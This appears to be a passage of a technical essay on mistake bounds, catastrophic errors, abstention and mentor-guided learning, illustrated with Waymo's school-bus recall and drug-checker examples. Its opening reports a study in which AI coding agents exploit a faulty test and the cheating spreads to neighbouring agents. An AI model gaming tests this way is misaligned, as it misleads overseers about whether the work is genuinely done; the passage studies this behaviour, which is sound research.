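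The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, unlabelled. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments in which Vaid changed only the record, because neighbours may resemble each other in other ways, but its result is consistent with theirs.

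Growth of this kind makes delay more harmful than the formulas imply. They include the decisions a learner makes before a correction arrives, but not the further errors that an uncorrected error causes. Early warnings worked much better than late ones. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if the system had already accepted it. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds.

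None of this contradicts a mistake bound. The agents read the rejections, but their weights were fixed, and reading a label does not provide the feedback the theory requires. Retraining them on the same rejections might have stopped the cheating. The study is evidence against assuming that errors are independent, or that an error stops recurring once a reviewer has caught it.

The spread also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose first record was empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty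 test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would begin to spread in ordinary use.

### School buses and a fleet of identical drivers

A documented error at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recurred between its discovery and its repair. Waymo's engineers correct errors by releasing new software to the whole fleet. No mistake bound applies to this process, but feedback, delay and the number of copies all affect how much harm an error can do.

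Waymo gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Software dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then sometimes drove on to make way for it while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Earlier versions also had the feature for making way, but it had not caused this behaviour. Updating one part of the system had thus broken something that used to work, much as retraining can make a network forget.

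On 22 September, the date of the first event that Waymo later traced to the defect, a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. A media report of this led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident but describes earlier ones as very likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

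Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in those 56 days, including about five million after the 30 October decision. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect, for events between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

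School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports further violations in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. The district counted five violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the new software was in place, though some may have involved cars still waiting for it. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the total in Austin was 24.

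The district had asked Waymo in November to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. This would have reduced the possible harm while the correction was still uncertain, because the cars would have met far fewer school buses. Waymo disagreed. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but nobody can compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers without knowing how often each meets a stopped bus.

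At least one later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Correcting how the software assessed blocking buses could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the worker gave the wrong answer.

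A mistake bound limits how often a learner has to discard a false belief. By that measure the original defect was one error, although it led to at least 12 citations. Parents, however, care about how often a car passes a stopped bus, whatever the reason, and the repair did not put an end to that.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The regulator kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot yet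 tell how quickly the errors are becoming rarer.

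## Settings where one error may be catastrophic

Christiano's low-stakes formula gives no protection when a single decision can destroy most of what is at stake. A mistake bound has the same weakness, because it counts a needless hold that delays a pharmacist by a few minutes the same as an approval that kills a patient. An error can also end the whole process. If the checker's first wrong approval leads the hospital to close the ward, it hardly matters that the bound allowed nine more errors. The proof of a mistake bound also relies on the learner using what it learns from each error in later decisions, which a drone can't do if it is destroyed by flying into a power line it hadn't known about.

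Suppose each of the checker's ten errors has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance that none of the ten causes one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the total chance of catastrophe is about 9.6%. The regret bound for a million orders allowed 1,860 more errors than the best rule makes. At the same risk per error, the chance that 1,860 errors cause no catastrophe is about one in 130 million. To keep the total chance of catastrophe below 1%, the risk per error could be about 0.1% with ten errors, but only about one in 185,000 with 1,860.

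### Weighting errors by their cost

One remedy is to add up the losses from errors instead of counting the errors. If no error causes a loss greater than C, a limit of ten errors also limits the total loss to 10C. Regret bounds also scale by C, so over a million orders the checker's total loss exceeds that of the best rule by at most about 1,860C.

Weighting errors by severity can also change which learner looks better. In the example with one dangerous drug combination, a checker that approves every new combination makes one harmful approval, while a checker that holds every new combination makes up to 1,023 needless holds. If a harmful approval is as bad as 100,000 needless holds, the first checker does about 98 times as much harm as the second, even though it makes fewer errors.

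This works if the hospital knows the possible losses in advance and could bear a loss of 10C. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows how it fails when losses are unbounded. In each round of the paper's model, the learner either abstains, which earns nothing, or follows a policy trained beforehand. Following the policy earns at most 1, but it can lose more the further the input is from familiar cases.

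For example, let this distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the expected distance, so the expected distance is infinite. If the loss is proportional to the distance, acting once without looking at the input has infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option, so they would have infinite expected regret after the first round.

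The theorem requires inputs whose expected distance is infinite, whereas actual harms are finite. But a finite limit can be as useless as an infinite one. If C is everything the hospital has to lose, a limit of 10C still allows it to lose everything.

Liaw and Plaut prove that in some settings no learner, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of inputs, T. In one such setting, every input lies at a distance of T from anything familiar, and the policy either earns 1 on every input or loses about T each time. Trying the policy once to find out which may lose about T, while never acting may forgo total gains of T.

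### The chance of getting through every round

Plaut and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on asking for help, replace the sum of costs with a probability. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is then the product

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

The formula is exact even if the risks in different rounds are related, because each payoff is conditional on the earlier rounds. Ten payoffs of 0.99, with a payoff of 1 in all remaining rounds, again give 90.4%.

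The learner never observes these payoffs, just as a hospital can see whether a patient died but not how likely the death was. Its only feedback comes from asking a mentor, who shows the right action for the current input. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe minus the learner's own chance.

Plaut and colleagues require this regret to be subconstant, meaning the total must shrink to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. The share of rounds in which the learner queries the mentor must also approach zero, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient.

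Ordinary no-regret learning requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, which is much too weak here. The table compares three learners with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. Each learner's risk is the same in every round, but its size depends on T, the planned number of rounds.

| Risk per round | Sum of the risks | Chance of getting through 10,000 rounds | Chance of getting through a million rounds |
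|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1/T | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 1/√T | 99% | 99.9% |

The first learner meets the ordinary standard, since its risk per round falls from 1% to 0.1% as T rises from 10,000 to a million. But the number of rounds grows faster than the risk per round falls, so a catastrophe is almost certain. The third learner is the only one whose total risk shrinks as T rises.

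Even subconstant regret offers little reassurance if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance of getting through ten million rounds is about 0.005%. A learner certain to cause a catastrophe would then have a regret of just 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues therefore think that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

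### Heaven or Hell

A learner that can find out about actions only by trying them cannot meet this standard. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One of the learner's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

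If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0, a learner that has to guess between them will lose an expected half a million in reward over a million rounds. Its mistake bound is still excellent: it makes at most log₂ 2 = 1 error, because there are only two hypotheses and the first choice shows which is true. But with that one error the learner loses all the reward, and it can't use what the error taught it.

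Any guarantee for settings where one error may be catastrophic needs a further assumption. Most research assumes that every error is recoverable, either because someone periodically resets the learner or because the learner can get from any state to any other. Some work gives the learner knowledge in advance, such as the exact list of forbidden actions. A smaller amount of work lets the learner ask for help. Liaw and Plaut let the learner abstain, which works if doing nothing is safe.

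### Why a mentor is not always enough

Access to a mentor is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that if the share of rounds in which a learner queries the mentor approaches 0 as the number of rounds grows, the learner's worst-case expected regret approaches 1. Regret here is a difference between two probabilities, so 1 is its highest possible value. This means that on some problems the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

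Their construction can be illustrated with a million drug orders, each described by one number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into 20,000 equal sections. In each section, one decision (approving or holding) is safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing which decision is safe in one section gives no information about any other section. The risk of a wrong decision is zero at the edges of a section, rises to one in 40,000 in the middle, and averages one in 80,000.

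If the learner makes 1,000 queries, it learns the safe decision in at most 5% of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and it will be wrong on about 475,000 orders. None of these errors is very dangerous individually, but their risks add up to about 5.9, which leaves a 0.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries, so that most sections remain unknown, and much smaller than the number of rounds, so that the risks add up. With a million sections, each wrong decision would carry so little risk that the learner would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it were wrong every time.

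The theorem holds even under conditions that favour the learner. The inputs can be independent draws from one distribution, and the learner can know all of them in advance. The mentor's knowledge also carries over between similar inputs, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar input, the payoff falls by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The learner can also know L.

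The problem is also hard because the learner must either act or query, cannot safely do nothing, and gets no feedback without a query. Most importantly, the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, because every section has its own independent answer and the number of sections grows with T. The class of policies used in the proof therefore has infinite VC dimension. The theorem does not apply to a class as simple as the ten-sign checker's, and Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves subconstant regret when the mentor's policy belongs to a class of finite Littlestone dimension.

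That positive result depends on local generalization. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be immediately fatal, so the learner would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding all mistakes is impossible in general, even when the VC dimension is finite and the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too heavily on a few points.

### Optimal behaviour in a ruined state

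Some guarantees ignore irreversible errors, even though they appear to cover them. They compare the learner with a better policy only in the states the learner has reached, and leave out the better states the other policy would have reached. In the Heaven or Hell environment, a learner that has chosen Hell therefore counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad.

In the hospital, a wrong approval might kill a patient and lead the regulator to ban the drug. The checker would then receive no more orders, so its error count from that point on would be zero.

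The stricter comparison starts the learner and the mentor in the same state and lets each follow its own course. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use this definition, under which choosing Hell counts as losing all the reward the learner would have received in Heaven. The product objective instead compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, but it includes the risk of catastrophe in each payoff, so a learner cannot offset that risk by performing well afterwards.

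### Agents that have to try everything

Asymptotic optimality requires only that an agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it then is, in every environment a computer program could generate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent in a trap meets this requirement. They also prove that an agent that meets it in all these environments will almost certainly enter any trap that stays within reach.

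An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs. If an agent tries one n times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps returning, a second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the agent makes one more attempt, and then give it the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its observations and actions are the same in both environments. In the second one it forgoes the maximum reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

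If an action has a 1% chance of destroying an agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and zero chance of surviving endless attempts. It can survive indefinitely only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that state "incapacitated", because a capable agent that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost many of its ordinary abilities too.

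The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found them could stop exploring. According to Cohen and colleagues, all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time faced the same fate even without this assumption. A weaker version of optimality, which requires only the average shortfall to vanish, leads to almost the same result. Either the agent is destroyed or opportunities for destruction stop arising regularly.

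As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle it.

An agent that simply maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown date, possibly never, and 1 from then on. At first, trying the uncertain action once is worthwhile. After it fails in round 100, the agent believes there is less than a 1% chance that it will ever give a reward, and another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The agent may therefore never get the higher reward, which Cohen and colleagues consider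 reasonable when exploring is dangerous. However, Ebtekar and Cohen note that such an agent may avoid traps or walk into them, depending on its prior.

The result applies to agents that learn about actions by taking them and cannot rule out any computable environment. It does not apply to the medication checker, which can learn that an order is dangerous from the pharmacist's findings, without ever approving the order. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that in fully general environments, an agent cannot guarantee safety without some outside guidance.

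### Failures per hour and per demand

Safety engineers usually limit how often a dangerous failure may happen, and set lower limits for worse failures. An official example is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large airplanes. It gives these limits for the average probability of each kind of failure:

| Severity | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
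|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure comes from a calculation that British regulators first made for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that 10% were due to the airplane's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. They assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them.

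Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses two measures of failure for industrial control systems. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, as an emergency shutdown might, it uses the probability that the system fails when needed. For a system that acts more often or runs continuously, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour, and the lowest rate anyone may claim is 10⁻⁹.

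A mistake bound provides neither figure. If ten errors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1. One machine would have to run for 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years, to bring the average down to 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour. The bound also allows all ten errors to happen on the first day, which would make the hourly risk that day far higher.

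A limit on the rate of catastrophes does not limit their total number. A million devices that run continuously for ten years, each at 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour, would cause about 88. If all those devices shared one learner with a mistake bound of ten, they would make at most ten errors in total, provided every correction reached every device before the next decision.

The FAA also does not accept a low calculated probability as sufficient evidence. With narrow exceptions, it wants no single fault, however unlikely, to be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Its probability figures apply to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, and they supplement engineering judgement. A learner's false belief produces the same error whenever the relevant case appears, unlike a part that wears out at a known rate.

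### What a small budget is good for

Even where one error may be catastrophic, a limit on the number of errors is valuable if it is low and the risk per error has a ceiling. Ten errors with at most a 1% risk each cannot raise the chance of catastrophe above 10%, however long the checker runs and whenever the errors occur. A fixed rule that errs on one order in 10,000, with a 1% risk per error, makes about 100 errors over a million orders and has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe. Over ten million orders, a catastrophe is almost certain. In the long run, a learner with a finite error limit is safer than any fixed system with a constant error rate, even a very low one.

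Designers who know the error budget also know how many errors the surrounding system has to survive. The FAA recommends backup systems that keep an airplane working after a single failure or some other "defined number of" failures. A hospital could let each approval release at most a twelfth of a lethal dose. Even if all ten errors in the budget were wrong approvals for the same patient on the same day, they would not be fatal.

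Another safeguard is a second check. HSE typically assumes that a human operator in a well-designed system has a 10% chance, or 1% at best, of failing to take the right action when needed. Suppose a nurse checks every approved order and misses 10% of the dangerous ones. The risk per error then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the total risk over ten errors falls from 9.6% to about 1%. If the nurse misses 1%, the total risk is about 0.1%.

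These figures assume that the nurse is equally likely to miss any dangerous order. Under adversarial timing, the checker's errors could all fall on the orders that the nurse is most likely to miss. A second checker of the same kind might not help, because two learners with a limit of ten errors each can make the same ten errors. The FAA expects manufacturers to examine whether supposedly independent failures could have a common cause, and HSE recommends using different technologies for different safeguards.

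Designers also have to plan for bad decisions that repeat the same error. Limiting each dose to a twelfth of a lethal one would not protect a patient from the roughly 11,000 bad decisions that sparse review and delayed feedback allow in the hospital example. No safeguard could withstand the hundred trillion errors that Christiano's estimate allows for a model of a human.

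## Asking instead of guessing: errors exchanged for abstentions

When the medication checker is unsure about an order, it could leave the decision to the pharmacist instead of guessing, then learn from that decision. Learning theory models this by allowing a third answer, "I don't know", called an abstention. The learner must keep both its total errors and its total abstentions low, but reducing one usually increases the other.

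### Answering only when all the rules agree

Under the unanimity rule, the checker answers only if all the surviving rules give the same answer, and otherwise abstains. The right rule is always among the survivors, so the checker never gives a wrong answer. It abstains only when the surviving rules give different answers, so each of the pharmacist's decisions eliminates at least one rule. With 1,024 rules, it abstains at most 1,023 times.

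An adversary can force all 1,023 abstentions. Suppose all ten signs matter, and the first order shows all of them. Only the rule that no sign matters would approve this order, so the pharmacist's decision to hold it eliminates only that rule. The adversary then sends the ten orders that show nine signs, the 45 that show eight, and so on down to single signs. Exactly one surviving rule would approve each order, so each decision again eliminates one rule. The checker therefore asks about every combination of signs, while halving would make at most ten errors and never abstain.

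The unanimity rule prevents both harmful approvals and needless holds, but this hospital only needs to prevent harmful approvals. A pharmacist looks at the order whether the checker holds it or abstains, so a needless hold is about as bad as an abstention. A checker that holds every order with a doubtful sign never approves a harmful order and makes at most ten needless holds. Abstaining is more useful when both wrong answers are dangerous, for instance if a patient could die without the drug.

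### The "knows what it knows" framework

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) turned this idea into a general framework called KWIK. An adversary chooses the true rule from a known class and then chooses the inputs. The run fails if the learner gives even one answer that differs from the truth by more than a tolerance ε. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must stay below a limit that depends on ε, δ and the class. The learner sees the outcome only in rounds where it abstains.

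Any KWIK learner that guesses whenever it would have abstained becomes an ordinary learner with a mistake bound equal to its limit on abstentions. Converting an ordinary learner into a KWIK learner can be exponentially harder, as the ten-sign checker shows.

The framework works well when there are few hypotheses. In an example from Li and colleagues, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that predicts fights abstains at most 379 times, even though the regulars can form more than a million different groups.

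The learner has to abstain more often when outcomes are random. To estimate one unknown probability, such as the chance of a side effect, to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it has to abstain about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) times. An estimate within five percentage points with 99% confidence takes 1,060 abstentions, and one within one point takes about 26,500.

Li and colleagues designed the KWIK framework for agents that explore. In their example, an agent chooses among three routes whose costs depend on three unknown numbers. After one trip along the middle route, an agent that fits a plausible guess to its data estimates that the middle route costs 13 and the others 14. It then takes the middle route forever, although one of the others costs only 12. A KWIK agent detects that its data do not determine the cost of one stretch of that cheaper route, so it tries the route. If an action could be irreversible,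 the agent would need a mentor to ask instead of trying it.

The guarantee against errors holds only if the right rule is in the class of rules the learner considers. If kidney failure and a second blood thinner are dangerous only together, a checker that has ruled out each sign as a danger on its own will approve an order that shows both without asking. In the KWIK framework it gets no feedback on that answer, so it will repeat the error every time. Li and colleagues left open the case where the right rule is outside the class.

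### Fewer abstentions for a few errors

Allowing even one error can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives a simple strategy. With 1,024 rules, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 32 rules disagree with it, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least 32 rules, so the learner abstains at most 32 times before its first error. That error leaves fewer than 32 rules, and from then on the learner answers only when all the remaining rules agree. It abstains at most 64 times in total, or about 45 times if it adjusts the threshold as it goes. Kosoy's query algorithm similarly asks only when the weights on the two sides are close.

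Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to try every floor in turn, which can take 100 drops in a 100-storey building. With two eggs, you can skip floors until the first egg breaks, and 14 drops are enough. A broken egg corresponds to an error, and the last egg must not break before the answer is certain.

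*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the optimal strategy for any class of rules. For 1,024 rules, the limit on errors and abstentions combined falls from 1,023 when no errors are allowed to ten when five are allowed. These limits are the same as those for a learner that may accept only a few faulty steps of reasoning, and they are exact for dose thresholds. Halving also has a limit of ten, but all ten may be errors, whereas the optimal learner makes at most five errors and the rest are abstentions.

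Sayedi and colleagues give a method that achieves this for the ten-sign checker without listing the rules. The checker holds any order that shows a sign known to matter and approves any order that shows only signs known not to matter. It holds any other order with two or more doubtful signs, and abstains if there is exactly one. Each error rules out at least two doubtful signs, and each abstention settles one. The checker therefore makes at most five errors, all of them needless holds, and if it makes M errors it abstains at most 10 − 2M times.

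Abstaining is much less effective if the best rule has exceptions. Suppose the best rule may be wrong about up to three orders, and the checker may make only two errors. After two errors, any new order could be the third exception, so the checker has to abstain on every new order forever. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that this can happen whenever the learner may make fewer errors than the best rule, even if the class contains only one rule. Allowing a few more errors helps a lot. With 1,024 rules and up to two exceptions, their formula limits the total number of errors and abstentions to about 8,350 if the learner may make two errors, and to 76 if it may make six.

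### Unusual inputs in an ordinary stream

For some classes, a learner that is not allowed to make errors has to abstain without limit. In the dose example, an adversary can always send another dose between the largest known to be safe and the smallest known to be unsafe. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues therefore studied a less hostile setting in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). Some inputs are "clean", meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert any number of others. The inserted inputs may be strange, but the feedback is always correct. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted.

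Errors count in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs, where they are called wrongful. If all abstentions counted, the adversary could raise the total by inserting more inputs.

In this setting, the unanimity rule works very well for doses. A clean dose leads to an abstention only if it is the largest safe dose or the smallest unsafe dose among the clean doses so far. For the m-th clean dose, the chance of this is at most 2/m. Inserted doses can only narrow the gap between the largest known safe dose and the smallest known unsafe one, so they don't weaken this bound. Over a million clean orders, the checker makes no errors and, on average, fewer than 30 wrongful abstentions.

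Other classes need a different method. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result so far for a learner that knows the clean distribution. The learner measures how much the surviving rules leave undecided about clean inputs. For each k, it takes the probability that these rules can still label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way, multiplies it by βᵏ, and adds up the results. The parameter β sets the balance between errors and abstentions. For a class of VC dimension d, the sum starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1.

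For each input, the learner works out what the sum would become under either answer. If both values exceed three quarters of the current sum, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value, so an error always reduces the sum by at least a quarter. After M errors,

1 ≤ (3/4)^M (1 + β)ᵈ,

which gives M ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3). The chance of abstaining on a clean input is at most 2/β. For a million rounds, with β also a million and d = 1, the learner makes at most 48 errors and on average at most two wrongful abstentions.

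### When the learner does not know what is normal

A hospital will rarely know the exact distribution of its ordinary orders. Edelman and Goel prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) that without this knowledge, the combined number of errors and wrongful abstentions can grow like √T over T rounds, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

An example of their construction has a million orders in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The orders in the first block are drawn at random from 1,000 variants of a drug, exactly one of which is dangerous. The second block draws from 1,000 variants of that dangerous variant, again with exactly one dangerous, and later blocks continue the pattern. One randomly chosen block is clean, and the adversary inserted all the others. The blocks look alike, so the checker cannot tell which is clean.

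If the checker approves every unfamiliar variant, it will err in about 63% of the blocks, or about 630 times in total. If it abstains on unfamiliar variants until it has found the dangerous one, it will make about 430 wrongful abstentions in the clean block. A checker that knew the clean distribution could recognise the clean block and abstain freely in all the others, so it could limit itself to at most one error.

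Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended this to a range of trade-offs. For any α between 0 and 1 and any learner, there is a sequence of T rounds on which the expected number of errors is at least T^α/32 or the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at least T^(1−α)/2. Over a million rounds, a learner that keeps its expected errors below 31 on every sequence must therefore have at least 500 expected wrongful abstentions on some sequence. Keeping expected errors below three raises that minimum to 5,000.

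They also gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. It creates a separate learner for each guess about which past inputs were clean, then combines their answers. Their February results left a wide gap between the lower bound and what this algorithm achieved. Blanchard and colleagues closed that gap in November. The limits in the table omit constant factors, and those for Yu and Blanchard also omit logarithmic factors.

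| Result | Clean distribution | Errors | Expected wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | d log T | At most 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | T^(3α), for α up to 1/3 | d² T^(1−α) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | T^α | d T^(1−α) |

If d is 1 and errors and abstentions are equal in number, the February algorithm makes about 32,000 of each in a million rounds, and the November algorithm makes about 1,000 of each.

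The November method uses a sum like the one for a known distribution, but calculates it from the learner's own history, without guessing which inputs were clean. An adversary could easily distort an average over the history by inserting many copies of one order, which would make nearly everything look settled, but extra copies do not lower a sum in this way.

Both 2026 algorithms assume that the right rule is in the class and that all feedback is correct. The results in the table for an unknown distribution also require the adversary to fix its insertions in advance, so they do not cover hospital staff who rewrite an order until the checker approves it. Both papers have results for adversaries that react to the learner, but only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. The November paper achieves its better rates without stronger assumptions. When insertions are fixed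 in advance and the learner gets full feedback, it assumes only that the clean inputs arrive in random order, which is a weaker condition than independent draws. However, its algorithms would typically take time exponential in d.

### What an abstention costs

These theorems do not count abstentions on inserted inputs, but someone still has to handle those inputs. If an adversary inserts half a million orders and the learner abstains on all of them, pharmacists have half a million extra orders to review.

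Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which abstaining has little downside. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait until the program has evaluated the condition. Waiting causes only a short delay, needs no human, and always reveals the right answer.

People's attention is much more limited. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files, and people who kept approving these requests eventually stopped paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced a more autonomous default for several subscription plans, reports that users approve 97% of the requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does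 not show how many dangerous ones users miss.

Careless answers undermine the guarantee because a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the correct rule. If a pharmacist answers 1% of questions wrongly, the chance that every answer is correct is about 90% over ten questions, but only about one in 30,000 over 1,023 questions.

A limit on the number of abstentions also doesn't control when they occur. Suppose a shortage forces the 40 hospitals that share a checker to prescribe unfamiliar drug combinations, and the checker abstains on all 1,000 orders that day. At two minutes per order, one pharmacist would need more than four eight-hour days to check them.

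In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some replies came late, which added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

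A stopped car can itself be a hazard while it waits for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of robotaxis standing still during an earthquake, flood or fire. Some of the cars in San Francisco also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff might have to move certain cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

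## Agents that defer to a mentor or to an estimate of harm

When the medication checker abstains, the pharmacist decides, and this has little effect on the next order. An agent that drives a car or looks after clients has a harder problem, because each action changes the situations it meets later. One mistake can lead to situations its mentor never faced, where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell showed that an imitator that errs on 0.1% of the situations its mentor meets can make up to about ten errors in a run of 100 actions, compared with an expected 0.1 if its mistakes didn't affect later situations.

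Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the usual remedy, letting the learner restart, works for a driving program that gets a new car after every crash but not for one that has only one car. Five designs offer guarantees without restarts. In four of them the agent hands some decisions to a mentor, and in the fifth a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk of harm is too high.

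### Acting only as far as the leading models agree

Cohen and colleagues give their imitator a list of models of the mentor. Each model assigns a probability to every action in every situation and starts with a prior weight. The weights change only when the mentor acts. In each round, the imitator takes three steps:

1. It ranks the models by current weight and selects a leading group. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
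2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With the probability left over, it queries the mentor, who then chooses the action.

Suppose three leading models of a pharmacist assign probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60% to holding an order, and the rest to approving it. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it holds the order with probability 60%, approves it with probability 10%, and queries the pharmacist with the remaining 30%. If the three models agreed exactly, it would not query.

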